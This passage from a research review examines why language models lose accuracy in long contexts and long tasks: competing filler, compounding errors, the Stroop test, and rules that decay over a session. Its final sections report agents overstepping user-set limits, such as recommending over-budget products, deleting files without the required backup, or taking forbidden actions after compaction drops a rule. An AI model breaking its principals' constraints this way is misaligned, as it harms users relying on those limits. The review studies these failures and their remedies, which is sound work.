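| Multiple-choice questions | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Programming | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

When Du and colleagues put the spaces before the evidence, so that the evidence was next to the question, accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. They concluded that length alone reduces accuracy, even when a model retrieves everything it needs.

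The results don't fully support that conclusion. The models recited the evidence in a separate run, so they could retrieve it when asked, but they may not have done so while solving the problem. Masking the filler also leaves in place the competing text within the list of 50 numbers.

Larger commercial models also lost much less accuracy. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 0 to 7 points depending on the task, while Gemini 2.0's results ranged from a 3.9-point drop to a 6.2-point gain.

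Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model first recited the evidence, then solved the problem in a fresh, short context. On school mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays added as filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. The fresh context removed both the length and the essays, so the improvement does not show which of them had lowered accuracy. Reciting also helped when there was no filler, raising accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2%.

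### Rival values

Masked text and thousands of blank spaces are unusual inputs. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Yinuo Liu (2026) tested five small open models with ordinary visible filler. Each context contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended with a question asking for the river's code. Neutral filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. Competing filler was more sentences about secret codes, each with a noun drawn at random from a list of 51, so some gave the river a different code.

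Liu measured how much filler reduced the probability of the correct code, and expressed the loss as the natural logarithm of the reduction factor. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B had a median loss of 0.004 when the filler was visible numbers, which means the probability hardly changed. When the filler was competing sentences, the median loss was 4.76, which means the probability fell to less than a hundredth of its original value. The model's accuracy stayed at 96% or more with neutral filler at every length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, but was 11% to 21% with competing filler. Three of the other models also handled neutral filler well, up to the 4,000 tokens Liu reports for them. The exception, OLMo-2-1B, dropped to 91% at about 2,000 tokens.

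Sentences about other nouns did little to reduce accuracy. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models answered 97% to 100% of questions correctly when no other sentence mentioned the river's code, but only 25% to 52% when at least one other sentence gave a different code for the river.

Part of this loss is unavoidable, because nothing in the task as Liu describes it shows which of the river's codes is correct. Even a person with a perfect memory could do no better than give each code the same probability, which with n rivals produces a loss of ln(n + 1). The table compares this minimum with Qwen2.5-1.5B's loss in contexts of 2,048 tokens.

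| Rival codes for the river | Model's loss | Loss from giving every code equal probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.37 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 2.48 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 2.71 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 3.26 | 1.79 |
| 6 or more | 3.45 | 1.95 or more |

About half of the loss would therefore occur with any reader. The model causes the rest, perhaps by committing too firmly to one of the codes. Competing text can also cause errors when the question has a definite answer. Liu cites research on proactive interference, in which a text repeatedly changes an item's value and the model must give the latest one. Accuracy falls towards zero as the earlier values accumulate.

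Liu also measured the share of attention on the correct sentence, averaged over the eight attention heads that focused on it most when there was no filler. This share was 0.51 to 0.77 without filler, depending on the model, and 0.17 to 0.31 with competing filler. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the share fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. Across more than 126,000 trials, the logarithm of the share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of length explained 2% to 8%.

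These figures fit the dilution account well, but mostly because the attention share differs between contexts with a rival code and contexts without one. Among contexts without rivals, where little accuracy was lost, the attention share explained only 2% to 10% of the variation. Liu also did not change the attention weights directly, so the experiment does not prove that the drop in attention caused the errors.

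### Masking as a test of length

The strongest evidence against Du and colleagues came when Liu masked the neutral filler. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96% to 99% of the time when it could see the filler and 48% to 54% when it could not. If length had caused this loss, the visible filler should have caused it too. Liu attributes the loss to the long gap that masking leaves in the position numbers, since models never encounter such gaps in training. A smaller model in the same family lost much less accuracy, so the effect of these gaps varies between models.

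Liu repeated the masking experiment on multiple-choice questions and again found that accuracy fell, this time by 11 to 18 points with 30,000 masked tokens. The original result is therefore real, but its interpretation has changed. A comparison of several kinds of filler on the same questions supports the new interpretation. With about 4,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B had the following accuracy.

| Filler | Accuracy (%) |
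|---|---|
| None | 59.1 |
| Neutral text, visible | 57.5 |
| Neutral text, masked | 53.9 |
| Blank spaces | 36.0 |

Blank spaces, which Du and colleagues chose as the least distracting filler, reduced accuracy the most by far. Their experiment with spaces before the evidence is therefore hard to interpret too, although it did rule out distance as the only cause of the drop.

Their result with essays is harder to dismiss, because essays are normal, visible text and models that could recite the evidence still solved far fewer problems. Liu's neutral filler was much less like normal prose, and the main task was to look up a code, which requires no reasoning. Liu accepts that length may still affect reasoning. The multiple-choice comparison with visible neutral text stopped at 4,000 tokens, so it cannot rule out an effect at 30,000.

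The study of rival codes is also limited because it tested only five small models, the largest of which had 3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have. In the competing filler, the average number of rival codes rose from fewer than one at 512 tokens to about 50 at 32,000. Every context of 4,000 tokens or more contained at least one, so the study cannot show whether thousands of similar sentences without a rival code would eventually reduce accuracy.

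So far, the evidence that contradictory statements harm retrieval is strong, at least in small models. The evidence that the length of neutral text alone harms reasoning is weaker, because the experiments with the clearest losses used unnatural filler. A better test would give large models reasoning problems in long inputs of ordinary prose and hold the number of competing statements constant.

### When the question and the fact share no words

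Even in retrieval, neutral text may reduce accuracy if the model has only a weak clue to what it is looking for. Liu's question repeated the wording of the sentence that answered it, which should produce a large score gap. The NoLiMa benchmark removes this shared wording. One question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the only relevant information in the text is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. To answer, the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki.

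*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports scores for two small models on this benchmark. As the input grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 36.7% to 17.2% and Qwen3-4B's from 30.6% to 4.0%. On a document-question task called QA-1, both models started at around 86% and fell only about ten points over the same increase in length.

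NoLiMa also tests outside knowledge, as Chroma points out, which probably explains why scores are low even at 4,000 tokens. But the knowledge a question requires doesn't change with the length of the text, so it doesn't by itself explain the decline. The paper's method, which adjusts the model's position encoding to suit the question, raised Qwen2.5-7B's score at 32,000 tokens from 17.2% to 29.1% on the same text, so the model was capable of answering some of the questions it had missed.

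### Current models

Models have recently improved most at finding one item among similar ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, gives results on a test called MRCR. The model reads a long conversation in which the user makes eight similar requests, and the model then has to return the response to a particular one. This task has a definite answer, unlike the river with several codes.

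| Length of conversation, in tokens | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% | 96.3% |

The number of similar requests stayed at eight as the conversation grew, so an increase in similar requests does not explain why GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, lost 18 points. Length seems to account for some of the loss, although the rest of the conversation may have contained competing text that was less similar. GPT-6 Astra lost less than four points, so better models can avoid most of the loss on this task, whatever its cause.

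Anthropic's results are harder to compare. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has one long-context test, ProgramBench, in which a model rebuilds a program from its compiled form and its documentation. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden checks, and Fable 5 passed 86.3%. Sessions ran up to a million tokens, but Anthropic did not break the scores down by length, so the scores don't show whether accuracy fell as sessions got longer.

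Anthropic did report scores at two lengths in its June 2026 card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, and Agentpedia, a website about AI agents, reproduces them. In the test, GraphWalks, the model receives a list of the links in a network and must trace paths outwards from a starting point. Mythos 5's score fell from 91.1 at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at a million. However, Chroma notes that a longer input means a larger network, so the task itself gets harder. On an easier GraphWalks task, where the model only has to identify the points that link directly to a given one, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens, so it could evidently still find individual links at that length.

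Independent tests also suggest that the effect of longer inputs depends heavily on the task. *LEAPS* (2026) compared three abilities as inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Recall stayed fairly steady. State tracking, which requires following something as it changes through the text, declined smoothly. Pattern learning sometimes improved at first, because strong models could use the additional examples, and then declined.

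*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its artificial tasks at 128,000 tokens and varied their difficulty. The models tested included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Several models did well on the easier versions, but all their scores fell sharply as the tasks became harder. A high score at a given length is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do on harder tasks of the same length.

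Some recent models lose accuracy long before their context windows are full. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses among set options instead of writing free text. All three became less accurate as inputs grew, and two of the three benchmarks went no higher than 16,000 tokens. One of those two was a multiple-choice version of NoLiMa, where added text would reduce accuracy especially sharply because the question and the relevant fact match only weakly. Restricting the possible answers did not prevent Jev's decline, since it still had to find the evidence.

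The most dramatic recent figures are among the least reliable. *GPT-5 vs Other LLMs in Long Short-Context Performance* (Esmi, Nezhad-Moghaddam and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four models could list which social media posts indicated depression. With 20,000 posts, or about 300,000 tokens, accuracy fell to between 50% and 53%. Guessing would have scored 50%, since half of the posts indicated depression. But the paper lists GPT-4's window as 32,000 tokens, too small for the whole collection, and the instruction printed for this task is for mathematics problems. The number of posts to judge also grew with the length of the input.

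GPT-5's accuracy was 53% because it left out nearly all the posts it had been asked to report, rather than because the long text left it guessing. About 95% of the posts it listed did indicate depression. Together with the accuracy figure, this means that it listed only about 6% of the 10,000 posts it should have found and wrongly included about 0.3% of the others. It may have missed the remaining posts, or it may have stopped writing the list early.

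## Decline during a model's own repetitive work

People watching Mackworth's clock made the same small judgement thousands of times. The nearest equivalent for a language model is repeating one operation many times in a single context, or writing one long output. The model's own output, including any mistakes, then makes up much of its context.

Some loss of success on long jobs is simple arithmetic. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, it completes n steps without an error with probability pⁿ. With errors on 1% of steps, 100 steps succeed 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37% of the time, even though step 100 is no harder than step 1. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how many steps, H, a model can complete with a chosen probability of success, s:

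H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that makes errors on 1% of steps has an even chance of completing 69 steps without one. If it makes errors on 0.1% of steps, it has an even chance of completing 693. A low success rate on long jobs is therefore no evidence that a model gets worse as it works. To show a decline, researchers have to find that the error rate per step rises during the job.

### A sharper drop than independent errors predict

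*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on tasks that repeat one operation. In one task, the model replaced every letter of a string with the next letter of the alphabet. In another, it added two long numbers. In the third, which came from quantum mechanics, it multiplied two strings of symbols, position by position, using a fixed table. The models could not run code, and an answer counted only if every part was right.

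Accuracy was nearly perfect on short strings, then dropped sharply around a characteristic length. The length at which half the answers were right ranged from 7 to 344 steps, depending on the model and the task. Independent errors failed to fit any of the 19 combinations that Hou and colleagues measured. Several other formulas fitted about equally well, including

P(all correct) = exp(−β · n · αⁿ⁻¹)

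Here β is roughly the error rate on a one-step task, and α is the factor by which the effective error rate grows with each added step. If α is 1, errors are independent. Fitted values of α ranged from 1.003 to 1.10. The table compares independent errors at a rate of 1% with an example in which α is 1.03 and β is set so that both give the same result at 100 steps.

| Steps | Independent errors of 1% | Error rate that grows with length |
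|---|---|---|
| 25 | 78% | 97% |
| 50 | 61% | 89% |
| 100 | 37% | 37% |
| 150 | 22% | 0.1% |
| 200 | 13% | practically 0% |

Short tests are a poor guide to how such a model performs on longer tasks. Its success rate is 89% at 50 steps, which would imply 71% at 150 steps if errors were independent, but the true rate at 150 steps is 0.1%.

Hou and colleagues compared whole answers of different lengths, not early and late steps within the same answer. The error rate may therefore be higher throughout a long task, perhaps because tracking the model's position is harder in a long string. They suggest instead that errors at different steps influence one another, and describe this influence with equations from the physics of magnets, but they say the mechanism remains open.

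If the influence is that one error makes later errors more likely, it cannot explain the sharp drop. The chance of a perfect answer depends only on how likely the model is to get each step right when all the previous steps were right. After the first error the answer has already failed, so further errors make no difference. This argument may not fully hold, because the models solved ten problems in each reply, and an error in one problem could have affected the next.

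Gemini 2.5 Pro handled longer symbol tasks when it did them in pieces and then joined the results. The length at which it got half the answers right rose from about 80 steps to 136 with two pieces and 155 with three. If errors were independent, splitting would not help, because the model would still have to get the same number of steps right. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash often made mistakes when joining correct pieces. It got the whole answer right 82% of the time with two correct pieces and 76% with three.

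Other evidence partly supports a constant error rate. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine mostly small or older models on four tasks and found that a constant rate gave the best fit in 28 of the 36 model-task combinations. But the exceptions include some steep drops in success. In one task, an agent had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting each link to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B reached a target eight links away in 87% of runs and a target 16 links away in 13%. With a constant error rate, it would have reached the farther target in about 76% of runs.

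Mittal also scored individual steps in long runs and found that accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last third. Mittal interprets this as a rising risk of error. However, agents rarely recovered from a first error, so many late steps may have been wrong only because they started from a wrong value. A constant risk of making the first error would produce the same pattern.

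The study also tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of context length. Success fell faster when agents worked with a shortened history than when they kept all of it, so Mittal concluded that the number of steps matters more. That conclusion is too strong, because shortening the history also removed some of the agents' own working, which they may have needed.

### When a model's errors lead to more errors

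Sinha and colleagues avoided inherited errors by scoring each turn separately. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number, even if the total was already wrong.

The models first answered without writing out any reasoning. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, yet its chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the task continued.

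To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Any decline that remains when the whole record is correct must come from the longer context. If accuracy falls as the share of errors rises, the errors themselves must be lowering it. The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning.

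Models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters that answered directly showed both effects. Even with a correct record, their accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, though it fell less in larger models, and errors in the record lowered it further. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, but they still became less accurate as the share of errors rose. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

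Self-conditioning probably comes from training, in which a language model learns to predict what is likely to come next. After a series of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation. Larger models are better at picking up patterns in their context, which may be why increasing model size did not eliminate self-conditioning.

Sinha and colleagues offer two reasons why training in reasoning might remove the effect. Such training rewards a model for succeeding at the task rather than for continuing the text plausibly. The software also deletes the model's reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may approach each turn more independently. The experiment did not distinguish between these explanations. Asking ordinary models to write out their steps did not remove the effect, and asking them to check their answers did not fully solve it. Deleting the earlier history reduced it.

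Reasoning also increased the number of additions a model could do in one turn. Without it, even the largest models could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hou and colleagues still found sharp drops when they tested GPT-5 and other models that reason. Reasoning can therefore protect a model from its earlier errors without removing the limit on how long a task it can complete.

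### Naming colours in long lists

In the Stroop test, people see colour words in coloured ink and have to name the ink colour. Reading is so automatic that they are slower and make more mistakes when the word and the ink conflict, such as "red" printed in blue. Psychologists use the test to measure executive control. Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan gave it to language models in *Deficient executive control in transformer attention*, published in PNAS Nexus in 2026.

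Dolan (2026) describes the procedure in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet received images containing one to 40 words and had to read the words or name their colours. Some lists had words that matched their colours, some had words that did not, and some mixed the two. For comparison, the researchers used neutral words and rows of the letter X.

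When words and colours did not match, GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly in lists of five words, 57% in lists of ten and 15% in lists of 40, according to Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed accurate up to 20 words but fell to 24% at 40. In mixed lists, accuracy on the mismatched words dropped to nearly zero. Dolan reports 1% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude at 40 words, probably from these mixed lists. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 produced similar results. People name about 95% of the colours correctly, according to TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic Stroop psychological test*.

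On the comparison lists, the models read the words and named the colours of the rows of X's almost perfectly. They could therefore see the colours and get through a long list, and failed only when the word suggested a different answer. PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test* also describes a case in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet received a ten-word image without instructions and recognized the Stroop test, but still named only seven of the colours correctly.

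Patel and colleagues conclude that transformers "lack an explicit architecture for the executive control of attention". In their view, telling a transformer to name the colour only makes it less likely to read the word, whereas people's executive control can suppress reading firmly and for as long as necessary.

The results fit this explanation but do not establish it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled lists twice as long as those on which GPT-4o had already begun to fail, although both are transformers. Patel told Dolan that more training data would probably let models handle longer lists, but regards this as learning one task rather than gaining general control. Models that wrote code to identify the colours tended to solve the test perfectly. Patel counts this as avoiding the test, as a person might by blurring their vision. This objection is fair if the aim is to measure inhibition, but it matters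 less to someone who just needs the right colours. Reasoning may also help in some cases: *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) reports that it improved models' performance on a single-turn test of attentional control, but not on a different, multi-turn cognitive test.

Self-conditioning could also explain part of the failure. Once a model has written "red" for a word in blue ink, its answers start to look like those of someone reading the words aloud, and the most likely continuation is to read the next word. Mixed lists would make this worse, because a word that matches its colour gets the same answer whether the task is to read the word or name the ink, so even a run of correct answers does not show which rule applies. The published accuracies are for whole lists, so they do not show whether errors became more common towards the end. Asking about each word in a fresh context would test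 this explanation.

### Shorter responses and the "fatigue index"

Agents that work for hours can also change in ways not directly linked to accuracy, such as writing shorter responses. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Humanize MLE Agents*, had six agents work alone on 75 machine-learning competitions. The agents' responses were on average 30% to 45% shorter in hours three to five than in the first two hours, and their scores improved more slowly. The researchers use response length as a rough measure of how much an agent reasons. But an agent usually finds the easy improvements first, and its later responses may be shorter because it has fewer ideas left to try.

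The same researchers then had two agents take turns on a shared project, each starting with a fresh context after at most five experiments. Late responses kept 86% of their earlier length, compared with 61% when agents worked alone. The share of competitions in which the agents won a medal rose by an average of 6.4 percentage points across six configurations, which used five pairs of agents. The improvement may come from the fresh context, the second agent's different abilities, or both.

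Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, propose a "fatigue index" that software can calculate after every token. It combines three signals, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

index = 0.40 · A + 0.35 · E + 0.25 · D

A rises as the model's last layer gives less attention weight to the original prompt. D measures drift, the distance between the model's current vector and its vector at the end of the prompt. E is based on entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. E rises when entropy leaves a range the researchers consider healthy, because the model either puts nearly all the probability on one token or spreads it too widely.

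Marwah and colleagues tested nine models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters. In their main experiments, on a model with 2.7 billion parameters, the index correlated strongly with how repetitive the output was, with coefficients of 0.82 to 0.86 on three sets of questions. The researchers acknowledge that this correlation is partly circular, because a model that repeats itself usually assigns high probability to its next token and so has low entropy.

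The attention signal can raise the index even when nothing has gone wrong. Attention weights must add up to 1, so the prompt's share tends to shrink as the output grows. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 100-token prompt would receive only 45% of the attention after 120 more tokens, which alone would add 0.22 to the index. The attention signal has the largest weight in the formula, but on its own it did worse than chance at picking out the most repetitive outputs. Drift alone did almost as well as the full index.

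The evidence that the index in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* can predict when output is about to deteriorate is weak, although the conference's plain-language summary presents it as a way to do this. When the researchers used only the first 20 tokens, the index's correlation with repetition fell to about 0.4. No output was longer than 120 tokens, about a paragraph, so the experiments also provide little evidence about long work sessions.

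Marwah and colleagues call "fatigue" an analogy and warn against taking it literally. The word adds little to the measurements and could mislead, because a tired person needs rest and may still be tired during the next task, while a model's index starts again with each new prompt, however long the previous output was. "Repetitive output" would be a more exact name for what the index detects.

### Rare failures in a routine task

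Naming colours and adding numbers require an answer at every step, whereas an observer on watch mostly has nothing to report. Models used as classifiers miss more harmful actions as the records they review grow longer. This effect comes from how much a model reads at once, and it could occur even if the model did not get worse from one record to the next.

Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, used a task that more closely resembled a watch. Three small open models called the same software tool repeatedly, and the calls failed at rates from one in five to one in 10,000. Mao expected the models to explain each failure at greater length as failures became rarer, until failures were so rare that the models would treat them as noise.

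The study measured the length of the explanations and the models' stated confidence, not whether they detected the failures. In the condition that Mao considers the best test of the hypothesis, a prompt told the model to explain each failure as soon as it happened, so the model could not miss one. The models also did not have to judge whether each ordinary call had worked, so there were no false alarms to count. Without hits and false alarms, nobody can calculate sensitivity or criterion. Mao makes the same point and treats the length of an explanation as a sign of engagement. The models did differ in whether they recognized a failure as unusual without being asked.

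If the prompt required an explanation, its average length peaked at 28 words when one call in 20 failed and was 17 to 19 words at the three lowest failure rates. The apparent rise and partial decline were statistically indistinguishable from a flat line, and the fitted curve explained less than 1% of the variation in length.

The runs were also too short to study rare events well. None had more than 50 calls, so at a failure rate of one in 1,000, only about one run in 20 would contain a failure. None of the 90 runs at the three rarest rates contained one. Mao therefore repeated those runs with one planted failure in each, preceded by a note describing a long series of successes and by a block of ready-made examples. This meant that the models read about the long series but did not make those calls themselves.

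## Rules that models follow early and break later

An agent may follow a rule for most of a session and then break it, although nobody has withdrawn the rule. The rule may still be in the context but no longer control the output. Or the software that runs the agent may have removed the rule through compaction, which replaces earlier context with a shorter summary so that a long session can continue. Users see the same result in both cases, but an engineer can tell them apart by checking whether the rule's text is still in the context.

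*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) describes a conversation in which a user told GPT-5.4, at turn 9, never to recommend a product that cost more than $50. At turn 17 the model recommended headphones for $349, although the rule was still in its context.

### Eight formatting rules in a long conversation

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) measured how compliance changes over a conversation in 4,416 trials with 12 models. In each trial, the model acted as an assistant investigating a fault in a web application. On the second turn, it read a policy file with eight formatting rules: three requirements, which demand some output, and five prohibitions, which forbid it. The user then mostly asked the model to continue. At a chosen turn between 5 and 25, the user asked for a detailed report on the incident, and software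 searched the report for violations.

The table shows how often Mistral Large 3 followed each rule, in percent of 30 trials per turn.

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bullet points | 73 | 53 | 37 | 33 | 27 | 20 |
| No code blocks | 100 | 93 | 73 | 77 | 80 | 53 |
| No headers | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 97 | 87 |
| No first person | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
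| No use of "however" | 100 | 90 | 97 | 97 | 93 | 100 |
| Include the incident number | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Begin with a status label | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| End with an audit marker | 100 | 100 | 97 | 93 | 97 | 100 |

Compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while every report included the incident number. But compliance with three of the five prohibitions stayed at 87% or higher throughout, so rules don't decay just because they are prohibitions. The task may matter as much, since bullet points and code blocks suit a technical report far better than the first person does. Gamage rated the ban on bullet points and the requirement to include the incident number as equally hard, but copying a number into a long report seems much easier than writing the report without bullets.

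Gamage has rule-by-rule records for only three other models. Qwen 3.5 followed the ban on bullet points in 60% of trials at turn 5 and 10% at turn 25. It added the required audit marker in fewer than half the trials at every turn. Nemotron's compliance with the bullet rule rose and fell without a steady trend. Gemma 4 had only two violations in 363 trials, and Gamage does not know why.

For the other eight models, Gamage recorded only whether a report broke any rule. Some complied so rarely early on that their compliance could not fall much. GPT-4o-mini, for example, broke at least one rule in every trial, even at turn 5.

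### Examples left in the context

One possible reason requirements last longer is that obeying them leaves examples in the context. By turn 16, the context may contain a dozen responses that begin with the status label, which makes the same opening likely in the next one. Obeying a ban on bullet points leaves no such example, because a response without bullets looks the same whether or not a rule forbade them. A response with bullets does leave an example, so it may make the next violation more likely, just as wrong totals led to more wrong totals in the experiments of Sinha and colleagues.

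Gamage accepts that this explanation fits the data but prefers another, that the attention weight on the policy file becomes diluted. Gamage argues, among other things, that if examples sustained requirements, compliance should be high from turn 5, yet Nemotron often broke them early on. This argument is weak because examples take time to accumulate. Nemotron included the incident number in 37% of trials at turn 5 and in all of them at turn 25, as we would expect if examples helped.

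Gamage also ran trials with about 10,000 tokens of added text describing 20 cloud-computing tools. If dilution were the main cause, this text should have lowered compliance throughout. In Mistral Large 3, it lowered compliance with the bullet rule from 73% to 50% at turn 5, but at turn 16 compliance was 43% with the text and 33% without it, and at turn 25 it was 20% either way. Gamage also tested neutral tool descriptions of similar length on two other models. These descriptions produced 38% of the effect of the cloud-computing descriptions in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama 3.3 70B, so the number of tokens alone does not explain the violations.

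Gamage infers the cause from behaviour alone, without measurements of attention weights. Gamage suggests a more direct test, which would replace the model's earlier responses with perfectly compliant ones and then measure compliance at a late turn. If compliance still fell, the model's own violations could not be the cause.

The rules were also harmless stand-ins for more important ones. Gamage argues that "never use bullet points" has the same structure as a ban on disclosing internal server names, but acknowledges that nobody has tested whether compliance with the two rules declines at the same rate.

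Gamage recommends restating the rules at least every seven turns for Qwen 3.5 and every ten for Mistral Large 3. The paper claims that this restores compliance but reports no trials in which anyone restated the rules. These intervals are also too long, because about half the reports already contain bullets by those turns. With the added tool descriptions, Qwen 3.5 broke the rule in 90% of trials as early as turn 5.

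### The same rule with and without a reminder

People often return to a task without repeating the conditions they set for it. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle this with 103 tasks involving files, email, finance and other tools. In one task, the user asks the agent to back up a data file before deleting it. The conversation then turns to unrelated subjects, such as Kyoto and Bauhaus architecture, before the user asks the agent to resume the deletion.

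The researchers ran four versions of every task. The history before the user resumed the task was either short or long, with about 6,000 tokens of unrelated conversation in the long version. When resuming, the user either repeated the rule or left the agent to find it in the history. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent completed the task but broke the rule.

| Model | Short history, rule repeated | Short history, not repeated | Long history, rule repeated | Long history, not repeated |
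|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 9.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 9.7 |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 31.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 4.9 | 17.5 | 25.0 |

GPT-5.5 broke the rule more often only when the history was long and the user had not repeated the rule. Most of the other models showed a similar pattern. Llama-3.1-8B broke many rules even when the user repeated them, but it failed to carry out half of the tasks in the hardest version, so its results are weaker evidence about memory for rules.

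This is stronger evidence than Gamage's, because the model, the task and the long conversation were the same with and without the reminder. The rules also concerned actions with real consequences, such as deleting data. The long history was short by current standards, at under 1% of the million tokens GPT-5.5 can take. Because it lay between the rule and the resumed task, the experiment cannot separate the effect of context length from the effect of distance between the rule and its use.

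The rules in this experiment required the model to take one step before another, and models mostly kept following rules of that kind in Gamage's trials. The difference fits the explanation based on examples, because in the backup task the intervening conversation contains no earlier backups for the model to imitate.

The chance of at least one violation grows with the number of tasks, just as the chance of an error grows with the number of steps in a long job. If the risk is 1% per task, the chance over ten tasks is about 10%. At GPT-5.5's rate of 12.4%, it is 73%.

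Shen and colleagues also tested remedies. In their own system, a language model reads each user message as it arrives and stores any lasting safety rule. When the user starts or resumes a task, the system adds the relevant rules to the request. A separate program checks each action before it happens and can block it or first carry out a missing step, such as the backup. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-4B with a long history and no reminder from the user.

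| Remedy | Completed safely (%) | Completed but broke the rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0 | 31.1 |
| General reminder | 50.5 | 28.0 |
| Keyword search of the history | 57.5 | 16.5 |
| Relevant rule added to the request | 76.3 | 4.3 |
| Program that checks actions | 77.1 | 2.1 |
| Relevant rule and checking program | 81.2 | 1.9 |

A general reminder barely helped, while restoring the specific rule prevented most violations. With both parts of the system, GPT-5.5 broke no rules, and its share of safely completed tasks rose from 76.3% to 94.0%. The checking program may do less well with rules that call for judgement, which are much harder to check automatically than a rule that requires a backup before a deletion.

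Models can also keep following a rule after the user has withdrawn it. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) reports this in an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote code in dialogues of up to eight turns. The problem grew steeply with the number of rules, but it appeared as soon as the user withdrew one and did not require a long dialogue. A list of the rules still in force eliminated the problem, and a single sentence noting the withdrawal reduced it.

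### When compaction removes the rule

Compaction usually starts automatically when the context approaches a set size. A language model then summarizes the context, with instructions that emphasize the goal, the progress so far and the next steps. A standing rule may seem irrelevant to all three if recent work hasn't involved it.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested the effect of this with nine rules. Five were company policies, such as a ban on email to outside addresses and a $100 limit on purchases. The other four were general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. The agent received a rule, worked through a series of ordinary tasks, and then received a request it could not fulfil without breaking the rule. Chen compared the agent's response to the same request under several conditions, with 27 runs per model in each condition. The table shows the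 percentage of runs in which the agent took the forbidden action.

| Model | No rule given | Rule in context, no compaction | After compaction | After compaction, with the rule kept out of the summary and restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37 | 0 | 59 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48 | 0 | 59 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
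| GPT-5.4-mini | 56 | 0 | 41 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| All seven | 47 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

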